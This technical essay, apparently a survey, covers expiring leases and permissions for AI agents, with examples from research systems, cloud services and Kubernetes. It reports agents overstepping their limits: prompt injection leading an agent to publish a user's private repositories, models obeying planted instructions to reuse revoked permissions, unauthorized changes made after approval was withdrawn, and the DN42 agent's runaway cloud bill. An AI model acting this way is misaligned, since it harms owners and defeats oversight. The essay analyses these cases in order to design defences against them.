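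Cloudflare's main argument is that agents spend most of their time waiting, whether for a person's approval or for a long job to finish. A conventional server costs the same when idle, while a hibernating agent uses no computing time. With 10,000 agents that are each active 1% of the time, only about 100 are running at any moment. Kubernetes (2026) also expects long-lived agents to be mostly idle, and adds that they need a lasting identity and a workspace. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) makes a different argument, that ending an agent may discard learned strategies, knowledge of its situation and unfinished plans.

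Cloudflare's guide tells developers to clean up when a project ends by cancelling the agent's schedules and calling a function that permanently deletes it. But if the agent might be useful again, the guide suggests marking it complete and letting it hibernate, because it costs nothing when idle. Leftovers normally accumulate this way. A forgotten agent still has its data, and an email could wake it months later, when nobody remembers what it was for. The low cost also makes agents easier to forget, since nobody will get a bill that reminds them the agent exists.

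The argument about lost knowledge is stronger, but it applies to the agent's memory, not to machines it uses for an afternoon. An agent could have a long lease on its memory and short leases on everything else. Vercel's distinction between sandbox and session already works a little like this.

A hibernating agent can't renew its leases. Jini had the same problem with programs that switch themselves off, and Apache River's *Jini Lease Renewal Service Specification* describes a service that renews leases for them. The service provides this help on a lease too, because otherwise it would keep renewing leases that nobody needed after a program disappeared. It can wake the program shortly before that lease ends.

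### The web shop with a broker

Suppose the web shop's owner sets up a broker. The agent works in a leased sandbox and has no cloud credentials of its own. For simplicity, every lease lasts four hours, and the three test machines share a cost cap of $48.

At 9:00 the agent asks for the machines for eight hours, and the broker grants them for four. The agent also asks for a copy of the customer database to try queries on, and for an hourly job to time the shop. The broker creates both and records what each is for. The agent doesn't need to request the 40 temporary files, because they are inside the sandbox.

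If the agent finishes at 11:00 and cancels its leases, the machines cost $12. If it crashes at 11:00, they run until 13:00 and cost $24. The database copy and the hourly job also end at 13:00, even though the agent never reported that they existed.

If the agent needs longer, it can renew at 12:30, which moves the end of the lease to 16:30. If it then asks for another four hours at 16:00, the broker extends the lease only to 17:00, when the machines will reach the $48 cap. LAP enforces its cap by refusing new tasks, but a rented machine costs money even when idle, so the broker has to limit renewals instead.

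The configuration line gets no lease. The agent submits it with its report, and the owner's approval can serve as the decision to keep it.

The weak point is the shop's live server. To find out why the shop is slow, the agent probably needs a shell there, and with a shell it could add the hourly job directly or save a second copy of the database, and the broker would have no record of either. The owner could restrict the agent to read-only commands, but then it might not find the fault. If the agent keeps the full shell, the owner still has to inventory the server before and after the task.

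## Granting permissions that expire

In the last example, the broker held the cloud account and the agent got only handles. Many owners will skip the broker and give the agent an access token for the account. Suppose the agent receives a one-hour token at 9:00 and rents the three test machines at 9:05. At 10:00 the token expires, so the agent can't rent a fourth machine. The first three keep running at $6 an hour, because the provider checks the token when the agent asks for a machine but not while the machine runs. The agent also needs a valid token to hand the machines back, so it can't do that either. Unless the machines have a resource lease, the permission lease makes them harder to remove.

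The right to rent machines still needs its own expiry date. The agent uses that right for a minute or two and the machines for several hours, so the same expiry date wouldn't suit both. An unused permission also costs nothing and doesn't show up as a running process, so the owner is unlikely to notice it. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of 435 works on agents that keep running or keep their memory, found mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them or letting them expire.

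The main danger of leaving an agent with a permission it doesn't need is that somebody else can use it. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub, where developers store and share code. With one kind of token, the assistant has about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, and can use them in every repository its user can reach. It needs only two of them, both read-only, to summarize the open issues in one repository. In an attack the paper cites, a malicious instruction in a public repository got an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them, using permissions the user's task didn't require.

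### What outlasts a permission

The effect of ending a permission depends on what the agent has already done. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that withdrawing access to a data source stops later reads but does not delete data the agent has already stored. A request the agent has already submitted may still go through.

An agent can also use a permission to create others that remain after the first one expires. Zhu and Wang (2026) note in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* that before a token is revoked, it may have created another token or started a job that no longer depends on it. The web-shop agent could use its one-hour token to create a login key with no end date, and it would keep its access after the token expired at 10:00.

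*AGENTCAP* (2026), a design for signed agent tokens, limits the permissions one agent can pass to another. The new token must expire no later than the old one, allow no more calls and permit fewer further handovers. These limits cover only tokens from the system's own issuer, so the owner would still have to stop the agent from creating keys directly with the cloud provider.

### Short-lived credentials in ordinary computing

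Expiring permissions are an established practice outside AI. A GitHub App, a program that a developer connects to GitHub, can get tokens that expire after one hour and work only on named repositories. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) suggests SPIFFE and SPIRE as a model for agents. SPIFFE is a standard for identifying programs, and SPIRE is software that gives each program a short-lived identity document and replaces it automatically. The program doesn't need a permanent secret, such as a fixed key for each service.

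One reason for short terms is that cancelling a token early is difficult. A service can verify a signed token without contacting the issuer, so a cancellation has to reach every service that might accept the token. *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* (2026) describes an alternative in which tokens last about five minutes and agents must keep refreshing them. To cancel a token, the issuer refuses the next refresh. Each refresh adds some delay, but this matters little if the agent finishes before its first token expires.

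Automatic replacement protects mainly against theft. A stolen token soon stops working, but the agent keeps receiving new ones for as long as it runs, even if its task ended weeks ago. South adds that when an organization retires an agent, it has to revoke the agent's current credentials and also delete the agent's identity from every connected system.

A fixed term fits badly with work of unpredictable length. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out, a token may still be valid after the task is complete, or may expire partway through. One alternative is to end each permission when the task that needed it ends.

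### Ending a permission with its subtask

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) introduces PORTICO, a system that does this for coding agents. It sits between the agent and its tools. Before the task, somebody writes a contract that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may ask for later, what is always off limits and which events end a temporary permission.

In the main example, an agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file, api.py, into another, serialization.py. It starts with access to api.py, the tests for that file and the command that runs them. When it needs the second file, it asks PORTICO, which checks the request against the contract. If the contract allows it, PORTICO grants permission by issuing two handles, one for reading the file and one for editing it. The agent must then invoke a handle to read or edit the file. Once the tests pass, PORTICO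 withdraws both handles, and any later attempt to use them fails. PORTICO refuses a request for some unrelated packaging notes because the contract never allows access to them.

Only events from trusted sources can close a permission. PORTICO accepts a passing test that it ran itself, a signal from the software that manages the task's stages, or a withdrawal by a logged-in person. If the model writes that a subtask is complete, PORTICO logs the statement and does nothing else. To reopen a closed permission, the agent needs a new trusted event, such as a new stage of the task or a person's approval.

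To isolate the effect of withdrawing permissions, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that gave the agent the same ones at the same moments but never took them back. Both completed all 10 runs and stayed within the contract until the subtask closed. When the agent then tried to read the file again, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts, while the other system allowed all 10.

The second system had no way to withdraw permissions, so it could hardly have produced a different result. The result confirms that PORTICO works as designed but leaves open whether an agent would misuse an old permission in practice. A smaller test gives some evidence on this. Qwen3-Coder 30B used a permission once, then received a planted instruction to use it again after the subtask had closed. In all six cases without withdrawal, the model followed the instruction and the forbidden action went through, whether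 it was a file edit, a change to version-control data or a network connection. With PORTICO, none did. Six cases with one model are too few to estimate how often agents would misuse old permissions.

PORTICO also hides withdrawn permissions from the agent's list of options. Hiding them seems to matter less than refusing them when the agent tries to use them. A version that showed a broad list but still refused old handles was just as safe. The agent made more forbidden attempts with the broad list in one test (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

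Withdrawing permissions leaves more work unfinished. On 37 coding tasks with five attempts each, agents completed 161 of 185 attempts under PORTICO and 180 under a fixed list of allowed tools, though they went outside the contract in about 8% of attempts with the fixed list. Agents that couldn't ask for more than their starting permissions succeeded in 21% of attempts. In another 42 runs on real Python projects, agents finished 31 with withdrawal and all 42 without it. According to Santos-Grueiro, the shortfall arises when a contract closes a permission too early or provides no way to reopen it, or when the agent doesn't ask again. Someone also has to write the contracts, and he did not measure how long that takes.

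PORTICO can stop the agent from opening a file again, but the contents may still be in the conversation, where the model can use them in its next step.

### Charging for permissions by the minute

Parkinson and colleagues propose a design that takes account of what the agent has already read. They call it elastic least privilege, after the security principle that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. Each agent always keeps a small baseline of permissions and can borrow more on a lease, up to a limit its owner sets.

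Keeping low-risk permissions in a standing baseline avoids the trouble of leasing them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) similarly suggests standing permissions for routine tasks that are easy to reverse, and permissions that adapt to the risk when the stakes are high.

The longest lease on a permission *x* is *L*/*w*(*x*), where *w*(*x*) is the permission's power and *L* is a constant. Parkinson and colleagues suggest a power of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration (changing settings or deciding who has access). With *L* set to 60 minutes, a read permission can last up to 60 minutes, a write permission 20, and an administrative one just under 7.

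Every borrowed permission also draws on a budget for as long as the agent holds it, whether or not the agent uses it:

cost per minute = *s* × (the sum of *h* × *w* over all borrowed permissions)

The factor *h* starts at 1 and rises when the agent makes many requests in a short time. The factor *s* rises as the agent gets closer to a forbidden combination, such as untrusted input, sensitive data and a way to send data out or change something outside. An agent pays 1.5 times the basic rate if it has one of these and 3 times the basic rate if it has two. The system never grants the third.

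These properties stay with the session after the permission has ended. An agent that has read private code counts as having sensitive data until its owner discards the whole conversation, because the code's contents remain there even after the agent gives up the file. This is stricter than PORTICO, and it blocks some legitimate work, such as moving private code into a public project, unless the owner makes an exception.

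An agent's borrowed permission ends when the lease runs out or the agent gives it up early. If its budget reaches zero, the agent loses every permission above its baseline at once. The budget refills over time, up to a maximum.

In a worked example, an agent has a budget of 600 units to fix a failing build. It holds read access to the code for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute, then adds write access, which raises the rate to 14. Six minutes later it publishes the fix and gives up both permissions, having spent 93 units. If it had taken both for 20 minutes at the start, it would have spent 240.

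In another task, a planted instruction makes the agent request access to one private repository after another. It gets access to eight before its remaining budget is too small for a ninth. When the budget runs out, the agent loses access to all eight, more than 40 minutes before their leases would have ended. It had already tried to publish through a public project, but that attempt failed because publishing would have completed the forbidden combination.

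Parkinson and colleagues have not tested the design on a real agent. The figures in both examples come from a short simulation whose settings they chose to make the behavior visible, and they warn against treating the figures as an empirical result. It isn't known whether a model that can see the prices would economize, ignore them, or save budget by leaving the task unfinished.

The limits don't depend on the model's cooperation. Over any period, the power of the borrowed permissions multiplied by the time the agent holds them can't exceed the starting budget plus the refill and any extra the owner approves. With the example's refill of 5 units a minute, the agent can use at most 900 units in an hour, enough to hold 15 read permissions for the whole hour. Slow revocation can push the total slightly over this bound. The bound assumes complete mediation, meaning that the agent can't get credentials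 any other way.

Even then, the bound limits how long an agent could do damage but not how much damage it does. An agent can leak a file in seconds, and a 20-minute write permission gives it enough time to rent three machines and forget them. Parkinson and colleagues would require approval each time an agent takes an action that nobody can undo, or forbid such actions.

### Checking permission at the moment of action

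An unexpired permission can still fail to cover what the agent is about to do. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) collects 17 security advisories, which are vendors' notices about flaws they have fixed, from the agent products Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered. For example, a Cursor user could approve a displayed command without seeing some of its arguments, and Claude Code could install a different version of a plugin from the one the user had pinned.

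In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts it was based on had changed. OpenClaw would run a script that someone had rewritten after the user approved it. It would also carry out a queued action after the owner had tightened the rules.

Shorter terms would have helped with these five at most, by leaving less time for something to change. They wouldn't have helped with the other 12, where even a new approval didn't match the action. We can't tell from the advisories how common either fault is, and 13 of the 17 concern OpenClaw.

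Santos-Grueiro's remedy is commit-time authorization, a check at the last point where the system can still withhold a change. The approval must still be in force and must be for this exact change. The facts it relied on must still be true, any earlier steps must be complete, and nobody may have cancelled the branch of work the change belongs to. The service makes the check and the change in one indivisible step, so nothing can happen between them.

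A single approval has to meet all the conditions. Suppose the web shop's owner approves a change to version 7 of the configuration file, and a colleague then edits the file, making it version 8. The owner approves a change to version 8 as well, but then withdraws that approval. A system that checks each condition separately would find one live approval (the first) and one that matches the current file (the second), and would let the change through even though no live approval covers a change to version 8.

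Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks on local services to see whether agents notice such changes themselves. The instructions allowed the agent to make a change only while the approval and its conditions held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of the conditions. The agent got either no signal, a notice, or a tool for looking up the current status. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished its task by making a change it no longer had permission to make.

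| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |

The totals for Fable are smaller because Anthropic's service refused many of its requests under a rule about cybersecurity.

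The first column overstates the agents' carelessness, since in 22 of the 36 runs they couldn't have detected the change with their ordinary tools. In the other 14, GPT still made an unauthorized change 8 times and Gemma 13 times. The status tool helped the models that used it. GPT looked up the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, but Sonnet did so in only 12.

A notice worked well for the three strongest models, but it has to arrive before the agent acts. In 12 of Qwen's 15 failures with a notice, the model had sent the change together with its preparation, before any notice could reach it.

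When the service itself checked each change, no unauthorized change went through. This was guaranteed, because the experiment judged changes by the same rule the service enforced. The agents' responses to refusals are more informative. In 42 runs per model, the agent still had a permitted option, such as renewing a lapsed condition. GPT found a permitted option in 30 of those runs, Fable in 29, Gemma in 27, Sonnet in 16 and Qwen in 9.

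In some software, better judgment by the model wouldn't help. LangChain, a framework for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves an action. It then carries out the action without checking whether anything has changed or giving the model another turn. In a test, LangChain applied all 28 changes that were no longer authorized. With the added check, all 28 were refused.

The check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds, compared with a simpler authorization check. It is harder to arrange when one service holds the approval and another makes the change, because the two can't easily act in one step. In that case, the approval service issues a reservation that can be used only once, for one exact change, and expires soon after it is issued.

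The reservation is itself a short permission lease. If the owner withdraws the approval just after the service issues a ten-second reservation, the agent can still make the change during those ten seconds. Shorter reservations leave less time for this, but more of them expire unused. In one test with 16 workers sharing a single program, almost no changes finished within a 100-millisecond reservation, while about 99% finished within one second.

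## Choosing how long a lease lasts and who may renew it

Other leases involve the same trade-off as those reservations. A short term removes leftovers sooner, but the holder has to renew more often and has more chances to miss a renewal. The 1989 paper on leases has a formula for how quickly the number of network messages needed for renewal falls as the term gets longer, and part of the reasoning also applies to agents.

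### Renewal traffic in the 1989 model

Gray and Cheriton consider one server with one file and *N* workstations, each of which reads the file *R* times a second on average, at random moments. When a workstation's lease has run out, its next read gets a new one for *t* seconds, and on average another *Rt* reads follow before that one ends. So one read in every 1 + *Rt* needs a renewal, and each renewal takes two messages, a request and a reply. Together the workstations read the file *NR* times a second, which gives

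renewal messages per second = 2*NR* / (1 + *Rt*)

Here *t* is the effective term. It is slightly shorter than the term the server grants, because the grant takes time to arrive and the workstation has to allow for clock error.

With a term of zero, every read needs a check, and the traffic is 2*NR*. Gray and Cheriton measured *R* at 0.864 reads a second on a workstation recompiling part of V, their experimental operating system. At that rate, most of the saving comes from the first few seconds of the term. With a ten-second term, 1 + *Rt* is 9.64, so the traffic falls to about 10% of the zero-term level. A 30-second term brings it to 3.7% and a one-minute term to 1.9%.

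These checks made up 30% of all the server's traffic at a zero term. The ten-second term therefore cut total traffic by 27%, leaving it only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expire. When Gray and Cheriton replayed the recorded file accesses in a simulation, short terms did a little better than the formula predicts, because real programs read files in bursts. The recording covered only one workstation, so their figures for shared files are estimates. With ten workstations sharing each file, the estimated saving drops to 20%, because the server also has to ask for approval before every change.

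A very short lease can be worse than none. If it expires before the grant reaches the workstation, the workstation gains nothing, but the server still needs the workstation's approval for changes. The 100-millisecond reservations in Santos-Grueiro's test failed similarly, expiring before the work could finish.

A ten-second lease is between eight and nine times as long as the average gap between reads. If an agent used a test machine every ten minutes, the same ratio would give a lease of about an hour and a half. But the formula covers only the overhead of renewing, and for a rented machine the owner also has to count the cost of idle time.

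### Weighing renewals against idle time

The following calculation adapts the idea to a rented machine. It is an illustration with invented prices, not a published result.

Suppose an agent uses a machine for *D* hours on a lease with a term of *T* hours. Each renewal costs *r* dollars, for a model call or a moment of somebody's attention, and the machine costs *c* dollars an hour when idle. The agent renews about *D*/*T* times. The work ends at some random point in the last term, so if nobody cancels the lease, the machine then stands idle for *T*/2 hours on average. That gives

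total cost = *rD*/*T* + *cT*/2

A longer term lowers the first part and raises the second. The total is smallest when the two parts are equal, which happens at

best *T* = √(2*rD*/*c*)

For one of the web shop's test machines, *c* is $2. If the agent needs the machine for eight hours and a renewal costs $0.50, the best term is √4, or two hours.

| Term | Cost of renewals | Cost of idle time | Total |
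|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | $8.00 | $0.50 | $8.50 |
| 1 hour | $4.00 | $1.00 | $5.00 |
| 2 hours | $2.00 | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| 4 hours | $1.00 | $4.00 | $5.00 |
| 8 hours | $0.50 | $8.00 | $8.50 |

A term half or twice as long as the best one raises the cost by only a quarter, so the owner can work with rough estimates. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs. If a renewal costs four times what the owner assumed, the best term only doubles.

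An agent that usually cancels its leases can have longer ones. If it forgets one time in four, the expected idle cost is a quarter as high, and the best term for this machine is four hours.

The idle cost has to include more than rent. Storing the copy of the customer database might cost a cent an hour, and with that figure the formula gives a term of 28 hours. If the owner thinks that the risk of a leak is worth $2 an hour, the answer is two hours again. Nobody knows that risk precisely, but leaving it out amounts to setting it at zero. (When the answer is longer than the job itself, as 28 hours is here, the formula no longer works well, and the owner should simply choose a term that covers the job with some margin.)

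### Allowing for a missed renewal

So far a missed renewal has cost nothing. In practice the agent might be waiting for a slow command, or the broker might be down, and the machine would disappear with the agent's work on it. Let *p* be the chance of missing any one renewal and *V* the cost of losing the machine. Each renewal then has an expected cost of *r* + *pV* instead of *r*, and

best *T* = √(2(*r* + *pV*)*D*/*c*)

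With a 1% chance of missing a renewal and $150 of work at stake, *pV* is $1.50, and the best term rises from two hours to four. If the work is worth $600, the best term is just over seven hours, nearly as long as the whole job.

An alternative to a longer term is for the agent to request renewal ten minutes early, so it can try again if the first request fails. If the two failures were independent, the chance of losing the machine would drop from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and the best term would return to about two hours. But they often won't be independent, because an outage that stops the first request may well stop the second.

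*V* and *c* differ so much between things that one term for everything is a poor choice. Gray and Cheriton suggest that a server could set a separate term for each file and workstation from the rates it observes. A broker could similarly set terms from its own records of how long agents use each kind of machine. Under Parkinson and colleagues' rule, more powerful permissions get shorter terms.

Cloud providers tend to set time limits by the type of work. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* covers a service that runs each agent session on its own small virtual machine and limits both the machine's idle time and its total lifetime. AWS suggests 5 minutes idle and 30 minutes in total for development, and 30 minutes idle and 8 hours in total for batch jobs. It gives a short reason for each pair but no calculation, and tells customers to start with the defaults and adjust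 them after watching how long sessions last.

### A limit on total lifetime

A lease's term limits how long a thing can last without renewal. Renewable leases also need a maximum total lifetime, because only that maximum keeps leftovers from building up.

Suppose an owner's agents leave behind two things a day. Without expiry, there are 730 after one year and 1,460 after two. If each one expires after three days, there are about six on average, even in the tenth year. This average is the rate at which agents create leftovers multiplied by how long each one lasts, an instance of Little's law in queueing theory.

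Unlimited renewal lets leftovers accumulate even when they expire by default. Suppose agents leave behind two things a day, and one in ten includes a script that keeps renewing its lease. The others still disappear after three days, but the self-renewing ones accumulate at 73 a year. To prevent this, a lease needs a maximum total length that counts from when the thing was created and that no renewal can reset. Keeping anything past that limit then requires a decision.

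Vault, a program that stores secrets and issues access tokens, offers both arrangements. According to HashiCorp's *Tokens*, a holder can normally renew a token only until it reaches a maximum age, which is 32 days by default. Administrators can change that maximum while the token is in use, and the change takes effect at the next renewal. They can also give a token an explicit maximum that later settings can't extend. Periodic tokens, however, last as long as the holder keeps renewing them, unless they have an explicit maximum. HashiCorp offers these for services that would break if they lost access, such as one that keeps database connections open for months.

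AWS limits each machine to eight hours by default, or up to 14 days for sessions that run on a different type of machine. The clock starts when the machine does, and nothing resets it. The session can resume on a new machine afterwards, so the limit doesn't guarantee that the agent's work ever stops.

An agent could get around a broker's limit in the same way, by letting a lease end and requesting an identical machine. This does less harm than unlimited renewal, because an agent won't request a replacement for a machine it has forgotten. The broker can still detect this by recording each lease's purpose and adding up the time for each purpose.

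### Who may renew

The agent is the obvious choice to renew a lease, because it can tell what it is still using. It also can't renew anything after its session ends, which is when most things become leftovers. But while it is running, it has little reason not to renew everything just in case.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines the related problem of whether an agent should get more authority by producing evidence that it can handle it. In the paper's model, the user sets a ceiling on the agent's permissions at the start, and the active permissions move up and down below it. Zhang and Zhang show that if the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, the system can't guarantee any limit lower than the ceiling. A passing test is evidence of this kind, because the agent can run the test and perhaps rewrite it. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires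 a condition the agent can't bring about, such as a person's signature, an outside evaluation or a calendar date.

The same reasoning suggests that an agent should be able to renew a lease as it likes up to the maximum lifetime, but shouldn't be able to extend the maximum itself. Its reasons for renewing don't have to be good, because the maximum applies regardless.

The second candidate is a heartbeat, a signal that a program sends at regular intervals to show that it is running. Vault's periodic tokens in effect use one. A service that renews its token every few minutes can keep it for "as long as the system is alive", in HashiCorp's words. On AWS's AgentCore service, the agent's own code answers regular pings, and the answer "HealthyBusy" means a background task is still running.

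A heartbeat detects crashes well, but a useless process can send one as easily as a useful one. The two endless scripts that Ash started would have passed any heartbeat test, and one of them only wrote a fresh timestamp. *Runaway Agent Issue*, a user's bug report about AgentCore, describes a more expensive case in which an agent stuck in a loop kept calling a language model, while an update that should have replaced its software waited for it to go idle, which it never did. Gray and Cheriton noticed a milder form of the problem in 1989. A workstation that renews its leases ahead of time keeps renewing them when nobody is reading the files.

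A missing heartbeat shows that a resource is unneeded more reliably than a continuing one shows that it is still needed. It therefore makes sense to end a lease early when the heartbeat stops, but not to extend the lease past its maximum because the heartbeat continues. AgentCore's default settings work roughly like this, ending a machine after 15 minutes of inactivity when it could otherwise have lasted eight hours.

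Zhang and Zhang would apply a similar rule to permissions, dropping any part of an agent's authority that it hasn't used for a set number of steps or since the last phase of its task. Without such a rule, authority tends to rise to the maximum allowed, because the evidence that once justified a permission stays on record. The agent can regain a dropped permission the same way it earned it before, so the rule reduces the authority it usually has but not the maximum it could have.

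A third option is to let the parent task renew. The agent that ordered a load test can tell whether the results have arrived, unlike the test machine's own software. Vault similarly links each token to those created from it. When it revokes a token, it also revokes all the tokens descended from it, along with their leases, so a holder can't avoid revocation by endlessly creating new ones. HashiCorp also describes how a job scheduler can keep a reference to each job's token and revoke it once the job is done.

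This works only if the parent ends. A machine created by one of the hibernating agents that Cloudflare describes could last for months because its parent does. Vault also lets privileged users create orphan tokens, which have no parent and survive when the token used to create them is revoked. An agent that could create machines with no parent would be free of its parent's lease, so only the broker should be able to create them.

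Finally, a person can renew the lease. People can judge whether a thing is still worth having, and the agent can't give their approval for them. But they may approve without looking, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's requests to run commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure alone isn't proof that users are careless.

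In Anthropic's tests, people stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), according to the website Hyrax. They stopped about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. An automatic classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in these results, because it used them to argue for a feature that replaces most approval requests, and the tests didn't involve renewing leases. Still, the drop over a session is a good reason to ask people about renewals only rarely.

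Ten agents that each use one machine for eight hours on two-hour leases would make about 40 renewals a day. A person who had to approve each one would probably soon stop reading them. If the agents can renew their own leases up to an eight-hour maximum, the person gets a request only when a job runs longer than that. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. This suggests that people read some requests when there are fewer of them and each matters more, though plans may just need correcting more often than single commands.

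A request to extend a lease should state the purpose and the cost so far, and the lease should end if nobody answers. Owners who can't accept a machine's lease ending over a weekend should set a longer maximum for that machine on Friday, while someone is there to decide.

### Counting actions instead of hours

A lease can also end after a certain amount of use. In Zhang and Zhang's model, each lease allows a limited number of protected actions, meaning actions whose effects the system controls, and ends when the agent has used them up. They chose a count over a deadline partly because a single number is mathematically convenient, and they note that a system could use both. Their work is purely formal, and they didn't test either limit with real agents.

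HashiCorp's Vault already lets an administrator limit a token by both time and number of uses. The token expires when it reaches either limit.

The web shop's token for renting machines works better with both a one-hour deadline and a three-rental limit than with either alone. A confused agent could send hundreds of rental requests within the hour if the deadline were the only limit. If the token had no deadline, an agent that used two of its three rentals would leave behind a token that could still rent a machine a year later.

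An action count is a poor limit for rented machines, because if the agent crashes, the count stops but the rental charges continue. Machines and files therefore need a time limit, and an action count is mainly useful for permissions.

Counting also becomes harder when an agent passes work to others. Zhang and Zhang require each sub-agent's budget to be no larger than its parent's, but five sub-agents with three rentals each could still rent 15 machines. This doesn't affect their proof, because it concerns which kinds of effects an agent can cause, not how many. To limit the total, a broker would have to subtract every sub-agent's rentals from the parent's budget.

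And a single action can be very large, since one request can rent a small machine or a whole cluster.

### The DN42 bill

An agent can run up a large bill before its access expires, as happened in May 2026 on DN42, a network that hobbyists run to practice the technology behind the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, describes how an agent asked on May 9 to join so that it could index the network. The agent said it had until the following week, when its key for Amazon's cloud would expire. The operator shut it down after about a day, with a bill of $6,531.30.

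The operator's account is hard to check. As Kelly points out on the blog of the software vendor Waxell, the original request requires a sign-in to read, and the operator's email about the bill isn't in the mailing list's public archive. The public information comes through Lan Tian, a DN42 participant who had no role in running the agent. Lan Tian quotes a message in which the operator wrote that they had stopped the agent because of the charges on their card.

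InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) traces the bill to the agent's setup for scanning the network at 20 gigabits a second, which called for five servers with 48 virtual processors each, along with load balancers and other services. The agent applied its setup template repeatedly, creating duplicates of the whole arrangement. DN42 participants estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job. Amazon later reduced the bill to $1,894.

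The key was in effect a permission lease, and the agent ran up the whole bill before the key expired. The agent spent an average of about $272 an hour over 24 hours, and six more days at that rate would have added about $39,000. Short leases on the servers might not have helped much either, because the agent was running the whole time and could have renewed them. They would have been more useful after the operator stopped the agent, when any servers it had left running would have expired without anyone having to find all the duplicates.

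The calculation of six leftovers has the same gap. It assumed two new ones a day, and with the same three-day limit an agent that created 200 a day would have 600. A clock limits how long each thing lasts, so the owner needs another limit on how much the agent can hold at once. With a limit on total hourly cost,

most the agent can spend on rent = hourly limit × hours it may hold machines

A limit of $6 an hour is enough for the web shop's three test machines and would have capped the cost of the DN42 agent's full day at $144.

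The broker has to work out the hourly cost from the provider's price list before it rents anything. InfoQ reports that Amazon's billing data can be up to 24 hours late and that its budget alerts use the same data, so an alert could have arrived after the DN42 operator had seen the charge. Amazon's log of new machines is only minutes behind. Tobias Schmidt, a consultant quoted by InfoQ, recommends alerts based on that log and a rule that stops agents from renting expensive types of machine.

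Some spending, such as on calls to AI models, leaves nothing running for a lease to end. InfoQ also describes a three-person agency that normally paid Amazon $10 to $15 a month and was charged $14,000 in one day. Attackers had taken permanent access keys from one of its servers and used them to run AI models. Keys that expired after an hour would have given the attackers less time, but at that rate an hour still costs more than $580, so the owner would also need a spending limit on model calls.

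## Removing what has expired

A spending limit keeps a bill from growing faster, but an agent's machines go on charging until somebody hands them back. When a lease ends, that is the broker's job. It can't count on help from the agent, which may have crashed hours ago or may still be using the machines. A careful broker would work through five steps:

1. Stop new work. The broker refuses further requests under the lease and disables the agent's handles.
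2. End the running work. It asks each program to stop, waits for a set time and kills whatever is left.
3. Delete the things that depend on the lease, such as disks and scheduled jobs.
4. Confirm with the provider that each thing no longer exists.
5. Record the result, including anything it couldn't remove.

The broker has to stop new work before it starts deleting, because otherwise a load-testing script could request a replacement as soon as a machine disappeared. It also has to keep its own record of the lease until the deletion is finished, because it needs the provider's identifiers in that record to find the remaining disks.

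### Ending a running program

Kubernetes goes through similar steps when someone deletes a Pod, a group of one or more containers that run together on one machine. According to *Pod Lifecycle*, the system first marks the Pod as terminating, and load balancers stop sending it regular traffic. Kubernetes sends the main process in each container a TERM signal, a request to finish and exit. After 30 seconds, it sends anything still running a KILL signal, which a process can't ignore, and then deletes the Pod's record.

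The 30-second grace period gives a program time to save its work, and a developer can lengthen it. Thirty seconds might be enough to copy a file of measurements off a test machine, but probably not a large database. Cua tells users of its sandboxes to copy results out before the deadline, which is safer than relying on a grace period.

A user can force the deletion, in which case Kubernetes removes the record at once, without waiting for confirmation that the containers have stopped. For a while, the list of Pods doesn't match what is running. If a broker removed its record of a rented machine this way and the shutdown then failed, the machine would keep running without appearing in any record.

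### Deleting things in the right order

Many objects in Kubernetes belong to another object. A Job, which runs a task to completion, creates Pods, and each Pod carries an owner reference that points to its Job. When someone deletes the Job, Kubernetes follows these references and deletes the Pods too. Kubernetes' *Garbage Collection* describes two ways of doing this. In background deletion, the default, Kubernetes deletes the owner immediately and its dependents afterwards. In foreground deletion, the owner stays visible until its dependents are gone.

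Foreground deletion suits a broker better because anyone who looks can see that the deletion is unfinished. However, only dependents with a particular setting block the owner's deletion, and Kubernetes can miss a dependent created while the deletion is under way.

Some Kubernetes objects represent things outside Kubernetes, such as a rented machine. Kubernetes' *Finalizers* explains how to ensure that the machine is released before its record is deleted. A finalizer is a key on an object that makes Kubernetes wait before deleting the object. If a test machine's record has a finalizer when the broker asks Kubernetes to delete it, Kubernetes replies with the code 202, "Accepted", and puts the record in a terminating state. Nobody can cancel the deletion after this first request. A controller, a program that watches for such changes, returns the machine to the provider and then removes the key.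 Kubernetes deletes the record once it has no keys left.

The 202 therefore means only that the deletion has begun. In an example from Kubernetes (2021), requesting a small configuration object after its deletion returns a 404 ("not found"). A broker should wait for a response like this before it records a machine as gone.

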